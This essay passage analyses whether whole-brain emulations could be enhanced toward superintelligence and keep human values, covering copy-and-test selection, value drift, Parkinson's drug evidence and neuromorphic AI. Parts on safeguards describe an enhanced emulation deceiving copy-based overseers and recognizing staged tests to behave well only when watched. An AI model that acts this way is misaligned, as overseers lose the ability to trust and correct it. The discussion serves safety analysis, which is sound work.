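But these were young brains, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that cortex loses much of its flexibility as it matures. The added part would have to stay flexible for years while the emulation learned to use it. Sotala also cites evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. All those animals, humans included, grew up with the brains they had, so the correlation is weak evidence about enlarging an adult brain.

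Attaching ordinary software to an emulation might bring quicker results. Sotala discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue in yellow or red light without reasoning about it. Someone with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two very different-looking programs do the same thing.

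People already get a lot of help from software through a screen, so a direct link adds less than the software itself. Also, if the attached module does most of the difficult thinking, the pair may be superintelligent, but only because somebody has built a very capable AI from scratch and connected a person to it.

Eth discusses a version of this in which people act as the limbic system (the part of the brain associated with emotion and motivation) of an AI that carries out their wishes. Connecting an AI to an emulated brain would be much easier than connecting it to a biological one, and Eth thinks emulations might be fast enough to make the scheme work, but this relies on Hanson's estimates of their speed. If emulations ran at only five times human speed, they would probably hold the AI back, and a rival could do better by using an AI alone.

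Finally, engineers could merge minds. Sotala and Valpola describe this as a split-brain operation in reverse. Between 200 and 250 million fibers connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half behaves like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola think joining two people would need a similar number of connections, probably at least millions. One brain implant they cite had only 96 electrodes, but emulations wouldn't need an implant, because a connection between them is just more data. They imagine that an economist merged with a physicist could notice a link between the two fields that neither would have known to ask about.

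The merged pair would probably have only one focus of attention, though, because a brain seems to support only one. Sotala and Valpola propose placing artificial cortex between the two brains to allow several focuses. Merging two adults would also be difficult because they have spent decades storing what they know in different ways, whereas the two halves of a brain develop together. Copies of one person would be much easier to merge but would have less to teach each other.

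### Copy, test and repeat

Nobody knows how much any of these methods would add, because there has never been an emulation to test them on. But emulations would let engineers make progress without understanding why a change worked. Shulman describes a process much like selective breeding. Engineers make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, give each a different alteration or education, and test them all. The best performers become the template for the next generation, and the engineers delete the rest to free the hardware. Some improvements would work only in that brain, while others might transfer to unrelated emulations.

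An example with invented numbers shows how much such a search might gain. Suppose ability is measured on a scale like IQ, where 15 points is one standard deviation among people. Suppose also that the effects of alterations on an emulation's ability follow a bell curve, with a mean of −5 points and a standard deviation of 5. About one alteration in six would then raise ability. The best of 1,000 altered copies would on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11 points (−5 + 3.24 × 5).

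That calculation assumes a perfect test. If test scores correlate only 0.5 with the true change, much of the top score is due to luck, and on average only half of the top scorer's apparent lead is real. The expected gain is then −5 + 0.5 × 3.24 × 5, or about 3 points.

| Copies tested | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| 1,000 | +11.2 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
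| 1,000,000 | +19.3 | +7.2 | +2.3 |

If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, going from a thousand copies to a million adds only about 4 points. Perfecting the test would add 8 points with just the original thousand copies. With a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer among a thousand copies would on average be slightly worse than the original.

Good tests of thinking take a long time. A ten-minute puzzle may be a poor guide to whether someone can solve a research problem that takes a year. A year-long trial would be much more informative, and an emulation running at five times human speed would finish it in about ten weeks. At a thousand times human speed, it would take about nine hours. Running emulations faster doesn't make them more intelligent, but it could determine whether engineers have time for tests good enough to identify the copies that are more intelligent.

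Such tests are also expensive. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour, giving a thousand emulations a forty-hour test at human speed would cost $1.6 billion. Once the candidates were more able than their examiners, the examiners would have to rely on problems with easily checked answers, such as proofs and computer programs. Nobody could be sure that candidates who did well on these would also have good judgment or other skills that are hard to grade.

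The total gain depends mostly on whether the gains shrink as engineers repeat the process. If every generation gained 3 points, ten generations would gain 30, and an emulation that started among the most intelligent people alive would end up well beyond anyone who has ever lived. But the easy improvements might run out, and a highly tuned mind might be easier to break. If the average alteration did one point more harm in each generation, the gains would be roughly 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the search would stall after a total gain of about 6. No current evidence favors either pattern, and even 30 points is much smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

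### Can a brain be extended that far?

Chalmers raises a more general doubt about whether emulation is an "extendible" method of creating intelligence, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction reliably produces human-level minds, but it isn't obviously extendible. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because making an accurate emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original person, who wasn't superintelligent.

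Chalmers concludes that emulation will not produce greater-than-human intelligence by itself and needs some other method to supplement it. His suggestions include modifying emulated brains, running them in large clusters, and using them to learn how cognition works. His objection therefore rules out reaching superintelligence merely by perfecting the copy, but leaves open how far modification could go.

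Emulations might struggle to enhance themselves if human intelligence is at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers mentions this possibility but doesn't find it very plausible. Human variation is some evidence against it. People differ a good deal in ability although their brains share the same basic plan, and the most able person alive is very unlikely to have every favorable variation. Emulations also need no skull or blood supply, so some of the limits under which the brain evolved don't apply to them.

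However, the variation among people suggests only that emulations could improve somewhat on the best of them. Going much further might require reorganizing the brain, and copy-and-test search is badly suited to that because it keeps a change only if the change helps immediately. If a better design needed ten alterations that were each harmful without the other nine, the search would almost certainly miss it.

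Returns might also diminish. An emulation that is 10 percent more intelligent will presumably be better at improving emulations, but perhaps only enough to make the next generation 5 percent better, and the one after that 2.5 percent. Chalmers uses these figures to show how an intelligence explosion could fail. If the series continued this way, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent.

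Understanding how brains work would help emulations enhance themselves more than any number of extra copies would. Sotala cites a benchmark for production planning on which computers became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. But programmers had written those algorithms and knew what each part was for. An AI's designers could make it easy to understand and modify, while nobody has documented how a brain's parts work. Hanson assumes people will still understand brains poorly when emulations arrive, so he expects only a limited set of useful tweaks.

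*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* is more optimistic. Its opening contributor predicts that cheap experiments, perhaps billions, would soon reveal how the brain's structure produces its abilities. This seems likely for some abilities but doubtful for general intelligence. Sotala describes an unresolved dispute over whether intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of separate tricks. If it is a collection, each trick may need its own long series of experiments.

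Eth thinks the brain's architecture limits emulations, but accepts that tweaks might take them beyond any biological human. Even if their limit is lower than that of AI built from scratch, it could still be high enough for superintelligence. Chalmers makes a similar argument about enhanced biological brains, which he expects to be "at best a first stage" because biology limits their speed and their architecture may limit their thinking. Emulations avoid the biological limit on speed but keep the brain's architecture.

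### Replacing de novo AI or designing it

Enhanced emulations would make AI built from scratch unnecessary if they could do everything people wanted a superintelligence to do, at a price that rivals could not easily beat. Price is a problem because improving an emulation's thinking does not by itself reduce the hardware it needs, and adding cortex or merging minds requires more. Designed minds of equal ability would therefore still be cheaper.

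Enhanced emulations would also be better than ordinary ones at designing de novo AI. A civilization might enhance a few researchers for this purpose and stop once they were somewhat more able than any human, before the alterations had much time to change their values. With their help, the second transition would then go ahead as planned.

Knowledge gained by enhancing emulations would also favor building superintelligence from scratch, because the more people learned, the less they would need an emulation as the starting point. To redesign a brain so that it thinks much better, engineers would need to know which of its mechanisms produce intelligence and how to improve them. They could then build the improved mechanisms into a new system and leave out the rest of the brain, which would usually be cheaper.

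The exception is enhancement by blind search, which means altering copies of emulations and testing them without understanding why some alterations help. If this kept working for many generations, a civilization could have superintelligent emulations without knowing how to design such a mind from scratch. Those emulations would be a substitute for de novo AI, at least for a while. But they would also be the most capable scientists who had ever existed, with complete records of their own brains, and one of them would probably eventually want to know why the alterations had worked.

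## Would an enhanced emulation keep human values?

The main appeal of enhanced emulations over AI built from scratch is that they start as people. A copy of a kind and sensible volunteer would be kind and sensible without anyone having to define either trait. But engineers would alter the copy, perhaps many times, and the appeal lasts only if the copy's values survive. Value drift is a change in what a mind, or a line of minds descended from it, cares about.

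Some drift in values would be a side effect of the alterations. Circuits that support thinking also help produce moods and desires, so a change meant to sharpen attention might also affect how strongly an emulation feels fear, affection or boredom. Salamon thinks emulation probably improves humanity's chances but warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast".

Selection would cause more drift, because engineers who keep the copies with the best scores or highest profits also keep whatever else those copies have in common. Shulman argues that at subsistence wages, a modest advantage in productivity could decide which emulations survive, so competition could force firms to adopt alterations that raise output even if these also raised the risk of insanity or changed values. He thinks that after enough rounds of selection, earlier generations might see nothing of value in the resulting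 population.

An unaltered emulation's values could also drift if its circumstances were strange enough. At a thousand times human speed, waiting one minute for a biological person to answer would feel like nearly 17 hours. The emulation could pause itself while it waited, but it would lose the extra time that made speed useful. Company from other fast emulations would probably prevent loneliness, but a small group of fast minds, perhaps all copies of one person, might still rarely hear from anyone who disagreed with them. They might also hold more power than any ruler in history, and ordinary people have often behaved badly with much less power.

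### Ten generations of selection

The copy-and-test method described earlier, in which engineers alter a thousand copies and keep the best, can show how quickly drift might build up. One trait that could drift is concern for strangers, measured here in standard deviations among people, so that someone at +1 cares more than roughly 84 percent of the population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each alteration changes this trait by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

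If the change is unrelated to test scores, the winning copy is as likely to have gained concern as to have lost it. Gains and losses partly cancel over time, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After ten generations, that distance is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6.

Now suppose that test scores have a correlation of −0.2 with the change in concern, which could easily happen if copies that worry less about other people concentrate better. The best of 1,000 copies scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected change in concern is −0.2 × 3.24 × 0.5, or about −0.32. Because these changes are all in the same direction, they add up to about −3.2 after ten generations. An emulation that started with average concern would then care so little about strangers that only about one person in 1,700 cares less.

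| Generations | Ability gained (IQ-style points) | Typical random drift | Steady shift at a correlation of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.6 | −3.2 |

The ability column assumes that scores correlate 0.5 with true ability and that gains don't shrink. Thirty points is two standard deviations, so in this example the emulation's concern for strangers changes more than its intelligence does. The cause would be easy to overlook, because a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in scores. The steady shift is smaller than the random drift in the first generation but larger by the third.

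The correlation could be positive. Eth cites Hanson's view that most emulations would be more patient than people today, and probably more trustworthy and law-abiding. Employers like these traits, but a reliable colleague doesn't always care about people outside the firm. Random drift is also a problem in itself, because a person has many values. If twenty independent traits each drifted like the one in the example, with no link to test scores, the chance that all of them stayed within two standard deviations of their starting points would be about 1 percent.

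### What drugs do to motivation

The size of each step matters a lot, and nobody can measure it without an emulation. Some indirect evidence comes from medicine. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. A single amino acid difference in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style.

Eth is more reassuring and argues that minor mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. That seems right for basic competence, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. It is less convincing for motivation, because a drug can change what someone wants while leaving their thinking largely intact.

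The clearest large-scale evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce the chemical messenger dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, and some of these patients develop impulse control disorders such as compulsive gambling or buying. The DOMINION study interviewed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. According to the review *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease*, 17.1 percent of those on agonists had such a disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of those not taking them. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that each of the four disorders in the study was at least twice as common among patients on agonists. Compulsive buying, for example, affected 7.2 percent of them and 2.9 percent of the others.

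A manufacturer supported DOMINION, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent against 6.9 percent. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, so some of the difference may reflect which patients received them.

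Effects also build up over time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients for five years, and about 46 percent developed an impulse control disorder. These were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist (plausible range 1.8 to 10 times), and higher doses and longer treatment increased the risk. An alteration to an emulation could likewise look harmless in a forty-hour test but change its behavior years later.

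Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) describe a likely mechanism in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. In its early stages, Parkinson's mostly damages the dopamine supply to circuits that control movement and largely spares the supply to reward circuits. A dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate the reward circuits. Someone enhancing an emulation could make the same kind of mistake by making a change that is the right size for one circuit but the wrong size for another that shares its chemistry.

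The changes sometimes affect moral behavior. Scanferla and Djamshidian cite a man who was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he began taking one of these drugs. He stopped when he came off it. Another patient adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. Others gave away money so recklessly that it threatened their finances.

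There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to emulations. The patients already had a brain disease, and most of those on agonists had no impulse control disorder when DOMINION's interviewers saw them. The man who was horrified by his own urges had presumably kept at least some of his old values, so his case is better evidence that impulses can change than that a person's deepest commitments can. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. Engineers could also reverse an alteration to an emulation, but they would have little reason to reverse one that had just won a selection process, and they would make the next alteration on top of it.

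Personality also matters. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, those with impulsive or compulsive disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before the illness. An alteration that is safe in one emulation might therefore harm another.

A precise edit might have fewer side effects than a drug that spreads through the whole brain, but making a human mind superintelligent would take far larger changes than any drug makes. We can't use the Parkinson's evidence to work out a figure to replace the 0.5 in the example, but it makes a figure close to zero hard to believe.

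### Who would go first

The first people to alter themselves seem likely to be less careful than average, and carelessness in this work could be disastrous. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain, and nobody will be sure that the copy works, so the first volunteers are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk. Those who then run copy-and-test on themselves must also be willing to create large numbers of damaged copies of their own minds.

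An emulation willing to create and delete copies of itself isn't necessarily callous. Shulman compares this willingness to that of a soldier who would die for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Such devotion isn't entirely reassuring either, because much depends on the cause it serves.

There is a little survey evidence about who likes the idea of uploading. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave 1,007 adults a story about a scientist who moves his mind into a computer, and asked whether he had acted rightly. Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculating self-interest and manipulation. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, which turned out to be weak, and they found the link with Machiavellianism in a later, exploratory analysis.

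A correlation of 0.18 is small, but volunteers would come from the people who approved most strongly. If they were the top 1 percent, their average Machiavellianism would be about half a standard deviation above the mean, higher than that of roughly two-thirds of the population. This assumes that people who approve more strongly of a fictional scientist are also more likely to want to be uploaded, which the study did not test.

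Other influences could push the opposite way. Many people keen on uploading also worry about the dangers of AI, although this may be much less common outside the small community that discusses both. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died would remove most of the selection for risk-taking. Eth expects public debate to favor uploading people who are more ethical than average, but thinks market forces would probably select much more strongly for profitable workers. A single organization that controlled the technology could choose a cautious person to upload first, whereas in an open market the first would probably be whoever was ready soonest.

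### Partly human values

A superintelligence with slightly damaged values might be much better for people than one with alien values, but it might also be worse. People who worry about AI built from scratch usually expect one of two outcomes. Either its makers give it good values and the future goes about as well as it could, or they fail and everyone dies. An enhanced emulation starts with human values and loses some of them during enhancement, which makes intermediate outcomes more likely. For instance, it might still want people to be alive and comfortable but no longer care whether they are free, which would be much worse than the best possible future but much better than extinction.

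Human values also include spite, cruelty and the wish to dominate. A mind with no human traits would probably not want to make people suffer, but an emulation that lost its compassion and kept its grudges might. This possibility makes outcomes worse than extinction somewhat more likely, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

The contrast between emulations and AI built from scratch was sharper when people pictured such AI as a machine with one explicit goal. Today's language models learn a good deal about human values and vices from human writing. They might also end up with values that are only partly human.

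### Keeping the drift small

Engineers who could measure concern for strangers accurately could remove most of the steady shift in the example. They would mark down each copy's score in proportion to the concern it had lost, which would reduce the gain in ability by a small fraction of a point per generation. Removing random drift would reduce the gain much more. If they rejected every copy whose concern had changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, only about 160 of the 1,000 copies would pass, and the expected gain in ability would fall from 3 points to less than 2. If they protected a second, independent trait in the same way, about 25 copies would pass and the gain would disappear. To get it back, they would need about 40,000 copies in each generation.

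Such screening also depends on good tests of character. Eth thinks emulations would be easier to screen than AI built from scratch because psychology and psychiatry already exist. Shulman adds that testers could put copies in staged situations and watch the emulation software directly. They could repeat a situation as often as they liked with fresh copies that had no memory of it. But existing psychological tests were built for ordinary people, and an enhanced emulation might recognize a staged situation and behave accordingly.

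Another safeguard is to leave long gaps between generations, so that each improved emulation has time to work out how to make the next alteration with less drift. After three generations in the example, the emulation has gained 9 points and the steady shift is only −1.0, so a pause at that stage might come early enough. But the emulations doing this research would already have drifted. If they learned to hold values fixed, they would presumably fix their own values rather than the original person's. Long gaps also work only if everyone able to alter emulations accepts them, since a hurried rival could complete ten generations while a careful group completed three.

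Unmodified copies of the original person could act as overseers. They would share the values they were meant to protect, and they could run as fast as the minds they watched. The long tests that enhancement requires would also give them plenty of time to observe. They would need to compare each candidate with the original rather than with its immediate predecessor, because a loss of 0.32 in one generation is easier to miss than an accumulated loss of 3.2.

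Every candidate would remember being the overseer, so it would know which answers would reassure him, which arguments he found persuasive and what he tended to overlook. A slightly enhanced candidate might deceive him more easily than it could deceive a stranger. A team of overseers copied from several people would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Shulman's short-lived copies, which start from a saved state and accept deletion soon afterwards, would prevent some kinds of drift because experience would have little time to change their values. Using such copies suits overseers, who could do much of their work without remembering last month's. It would also limit the effects of power and isolation. But it wouldn't protect against the effects of alterations, because an altered emulation's saved state includes them. Resetting would also preserve bad values as well as good ones. Salamon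 jokes that Big Brother could use it to keep people's goals in a particular arrangement.

Finally, emulations might protect their own values. Eth expects them to avoid modifications that would turn them into agents they did not want to become. This is reasonable where an emulation can foresee the change and is free to refuse it, since most people would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. Often neither condition would hold, because side effects are hard to foresee and, in a competitive economy, the employer might make the decision.

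The wish to stay the same could also weaken as other values changed. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that many Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorders don't regard their behavior as a problem, and that others hide it out of shame. But *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* found no systematic difference between patients' and caregivers' assessments, and on some measures the patients reported slightly more trouble. So it is worth asking an altered emulation whether it has changed, but its answer shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

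Some emulations would even want their successors to have different values. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, that cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. A cares equally about both, so it would want them to care about each other, even though A doesn't care about its own fellow copies. A would therefore have a reason to alter B and C. That change seems benign, but it means a selfish emulation might deliberately start value drift.

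### The copies that fail

In the ten-generation example, engineers create 10,000 altered copies and keep ten of them, one from each generation. If Shulman is right about the effects of most alterations, many of the others would be badly impaired or mentally ill.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine the ethics of such a process through an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tests and adjusts her until she is useful and safe. It stages false escapes to see what she will do, erases her memory when she chooses badly, and deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including wrongful creation, destruction, deception and brainwashing, and the infliction of suffering. They argue that an ethical process would have to avoid or justify all ten,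 but they don't claim that such a process is impossible.

Bradley and Saad argue that storing the failed copies instead of deleting them would at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation, and that someone would still have to ensure that nobody ever destroyed the backups. Making the successful copies very happy wouldn't help the failed ones, because a benefit to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another.

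Consent looks more promising for enhancement than for Emma, who starts as a blend of many brains and so can't be asked beforehand. A volunteer for copy-and-test can be asked, and every copy will remember agreeing. The volunteer might sincerely regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. But consent to a harmful procedure normally has to be informed and lasting, and a copy that wakes up terrified or psychotic may want to withdraw it. Reliable tests of character also require deception. The volunteer could agree in advance to some deception, as people do in psychology experiments, but probably not to every situation the testers might later invent.

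The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50 percent probability to Emma having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent probability to her interests mattering as much as an ordinary human's. Even at 1 percent, an experiment on 10,000 copies has the same expected number of human-level victims as an experiment on 100 people.

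The safeguards would require testing more copies. Protecting just two traits as strictly as in the example, without giving up any ability, would raise the total over ten generations from 10,000 copies to about 400,000. An engineer who cared about the copies would have a strong reason to test fewer, but would then have to accept slower progress or more drift.

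## Would brain research lead to neuromorphic AI instead?

Researchers who wanted superintelligence without damaging thousands of copies could stop altering emulations and try to learn how brains produce intelligence. They could then build neuromorphic AI based on what they found. If that AI became superintelligent, an emulation civilization might never need to build superintelligence from scratch.

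The same research could produce neuromorphic AI before anyone had made a whole brain emulation. In that case, no emulation civilization would form, and biological people would have to manage brainlike AI by themselves.

### If neuromorphic AI comes first

*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes how people would probably make an emulation. They would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would map the connections between neurons, and researchers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated technology but no new deep theory.

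Bostrom thinks a crude emulation, with a distorted version of someone's mind, would probably come before a faithful one. He thinks the research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude emulation. People already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. If the brain has only a few more basic principles, programmers could find and use them without getting all the biology right.

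Eth argues that neuromorphic AI requires less understanding of biological details than emulation does, but more understanding of concepts. For example, neurons use around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators, and reproducing a particular person may require modeling many of them. A neuromorphic designer who doesn't understand one of these chemicals can substitute an ordinary algorithm that does the same general job.

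Neuromorphic designers also have an easier goal. They know roughly what human intelligence does, such as learning languages and writing programs, and they can check whether their system does it too. An emulation has to reproduce countless quirks that nobody has listed. Even in worms, biologists don't know all the behaviors that the nervous system evolved to produce.

AI developers might not need to discover any principles. Before anyone scanned a whole human brain, researchers would scan many smaller pieces, perhaps starting at the size of an insect's brain and working up to a monkey's. Developers could train a neural network to reproduce the wiring and activity in these scans, much as they train language models to reproduce text. This method is called brain imitation learning. The trained network would not be a copy of anyone, but it might learn general ways of representing the world that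 further training could build on. The data would be very expensive and would accumulate for years or decades before the first person was emulated, so someone would very likely use it for other purposes in the meantime.

One objection is that evolution fitted the brain's architecture to its own neurons, so the design might not help a network whose artificial neurons behave quite differently. This is a good reason to doubt the value of copying a wiring diagram, but it is a weaker objection to imitation learning, which only requires the network to produce similar patterns in its own way.

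Another objection is that AI has done very well without much help from neuroscience. Today's networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls that framework "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. If such a poor description of the brain was enough to start the field, better ones might help a lot or might be unnecessary.

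But people who hope for an emulation civilization can't easily rely on this objection. Emulations could dominate an economy that already had advanced AI only if they could do something the AI couldn't. Researchers would probably get at least part of that ability working in a computer before they could emulate a whole person, and AI developers could use that part. If people valued emulations for being trustworthy rather than for being more able, that might justify making a few as advisers or overseers, but it probably wouldn't support a whole economy.

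### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Partial emulations are the main reason to think that emulation research could do more harm than good. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron counts as one. Researchers could avoid making them only by going from knowing almost nothing to knowing almost everything in one step. That could happen if, for example, a scanner gave no data until its makers had perfected it, but science rarely works that way. Critics of emulation research therefore expect a long period in which AI developers can use the results but nobody has emulated a complete and trustworthy human mind. On one estimate, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be worse than solving none.

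Machine learning could make this period more dangerous. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation project must be able to record brain activity, reconstruct the wiring and model the result. They expect that physical and ethical limits will prevent recording individual cells across the human brain, probably permanently. Modelers will have to guess many details of how the cells behave from animal studies or the cells' structure, or else train the model by adjusting the unknown values until the whole model performs well. Two prominent fruit fly models from 2024 used this kind of training, one on the flies' overall behavior and the other on performance at a task.

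A team might map a woman's brain without knowing the rules by which her synapses change over hours and days. It could then train a substitute rule by rewarding the emulation whenever it learns well. Many rules would earn that reward, and the training wouldn't favor the one her brain used. The emulation might behave just as she would for the first 30 seconds, because the substitute rule would have had little time to change its synapses. After a month of learning by that rule, it might be very capable but no longer much like her.

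The training has made the model more capable but not much more human, and the team could do the same for each remaining gap. It could instead reward the model for imitating people, but that might not produce a human mind either. Language models imitate human writing very well without working like people inside.

A project could try to keep its results from AI developers in other ways. It could emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out long-term learning, which is probably what developers would want most. But an emulation that couldn't learn might be no more useful than a language model. The project could also work in secret, though it would have to be very large and avoid leaks for many years.

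Even a project that copied brains without trying to understand them would develop tools that could copy part of one. Somebody else could use those tools to copy a mouse's cortex, make the copy many times larger and train it like any other AI. The enlarged cortex might be useless, but people would probably try building one.

People can easily put brain models to unexpected uses outside neuroscience. In one harmless example, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Engineer turns simulated fly brain into a crypto day trader*, an engineer fed price charts to a simulation of 166,700 fly neurons and then posted the program online.

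Parts of a brain will almost certainly run on computers before a whole person does, as the critics argue. They have less evidence about how much those parts would add to AI. The cortex's learning rule might add a great deal, but even an excellent model of one neuron might add nothing.

### Flourish

Some companies are looking directly for the useful parts of the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (June 2026) cites a *Wired* report that Flourish, which develops brain-inspired AI, had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Alphabet's investment arm GV. Flourish wants its models to use far less power than large language models. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

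Flourish's longer-term aim is more ambitious. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, relaying *Wired*'s reporting, describes a bet that neuroscientists and AI researchers can together find a single core algorithm in the brain. Flourish hopes to use what it learns to build AI, not to emulate anyone, and wants that AI to learn continuously instead of mostly in one long period of training.

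Rob Williams pitched the idea to Bezos by writing a press release as if the product already existed. The investment shows that rich and well-informed people think AI researchers can still learn from the brain. That is some evidence that they can, but nobody has shown that there is a core algorithm to find. The money does change the market for partial emulations, because if an emulation project published a better way to record how synapses change during learning, at least one company would have hundreds of millions of dollars to exploit it.

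If Flourish succeeded first, the case against emulation research would weaken. AI developers would already have the most dangerous knowledge about the brain, so an emulation project would reveal less that was new to them. It might then make sense to hurry towards a complete emulation before anyone turned the algorithm into a superintelligence.

### Which parts of the brain to map

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brainlike AI, thinks it matters which parts of the brain people study. He agrees that a project to create true human emulations would probably do harm. But he is enthusiastic about some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons, because he thinks it could help people more with aligning AI than with building it.

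Byrnes believes that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Innate drives come from other regions, such as the hypothalamus, where a few thousand small groups of neurons each do a particular job, like keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that scientists work out about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, but it wouldn't explain what makes people compassionate.

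Byrnes doesn't expect the same map to reveal much about the cortex. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with a detailed map of a small piece of it. Because the cortex repeats similar circuits, a map of the whole would mostly repeat what that piece shows. It would also capture the cortex at only one moment, so it might contain what an animal had learned but would show little about how the animal learned it.

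He also argues that developers need a powerful way of learning to build AGI, so somebody will look for one whatever safety researchers do. Developers don't need to know why people are kind, so that knowledge may come too late to be of use unless someone sets out to study the drives.

Critics reply that a published mouse connectome would still make it easier to emulate a mouse, and so to enlarge the emulation's cortex. They also doubt that we can learn much about alignment from research on drives. They think you can't predict what a mind's values will lead to as it becomes more intelligent without also understanding its intelligence, and that this understanding is the dangerous part.

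Byrnes seems to be right that researchers could gain one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other, at least to some extent. They could map the deep circuits and leave out most of the cortex, but they would miss part of how the drives work, since the drives act partly through their connections to the cortex. This might also be difficult if the best imaging methods reach only the outer part of the brain at first, because the cortex would then be the easiest region to map.

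Eth recommends nanoscale probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside synapses in a living brain, as a technology that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Emulation probably can't succeed without them, whereas neuromorphic AI might. Eth expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive fairly close together because they have so much in common, so speeding one up slightly could change which comes first. But these probes would also produce the detailed recordings that brain imitation learning needs. If that method works well, better probes could speed up neuromorphic AI more than emulation.

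### The J-curve

Eth's J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the brain combines two effects. As AI becomes more brain-like, messiness steadily reduces its safety, while human values add little safety until the AI is nearly a full copy of a brain, when their contribution rises steeply.

Bostrom also objects to neuromorphic AI because people could build it without fully understanding it, and compares this to copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Someone who worked out AI from first principles would have to understand it, and might be able to prove theorems about how it would behave.

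A formula with invented numbers shows how much the J depends on its assumptions. The safety score is 0.5 − ms + 0.6sⁿ, where s is the similarity to a human brain, from 0 for none to 1 for a full copy. The total amount that messiness lowers the score is m, and a larger n means that human values arrive at a higher similarity.

| Assumptions | Similarity at the lowest point | Safety score there | Similarity needed to get back to 0.5 |
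|---|---|---|---|
| Messiness costs 0.3, values arrive late (n = 10) | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Messiness costs 0.3, values arrive gradually (n = 3) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Messiness costs 0.1, values arrive late (n = 10) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Messiness costs nothing | No dip | – | – |

Under the assumptions in the top row, a project that stalled nine-tenths of the way to a human brain would produce something less safe than AI built from scratch. Under those in the second row, the result would have become safer than AI built from scratch long before that stage.

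The assumption about messiness has become less plausible. In 2017, Eth described de novo AI as the work of programmers who think up intelligent algorithms. The leading systems of 2026 are trained networks containing vast quantities of numbers that no programmer chose. They may be easier to study than a brain, since developers can read every number, but they are far from Bostrom's ideal of a system with provable behavior. If they are about as messy as neuromorphic AI would be, the table's last row applies and the dip disappears. Neuromorphic AI might then be no worse than what people are already building, though that wouldn't make it safe.

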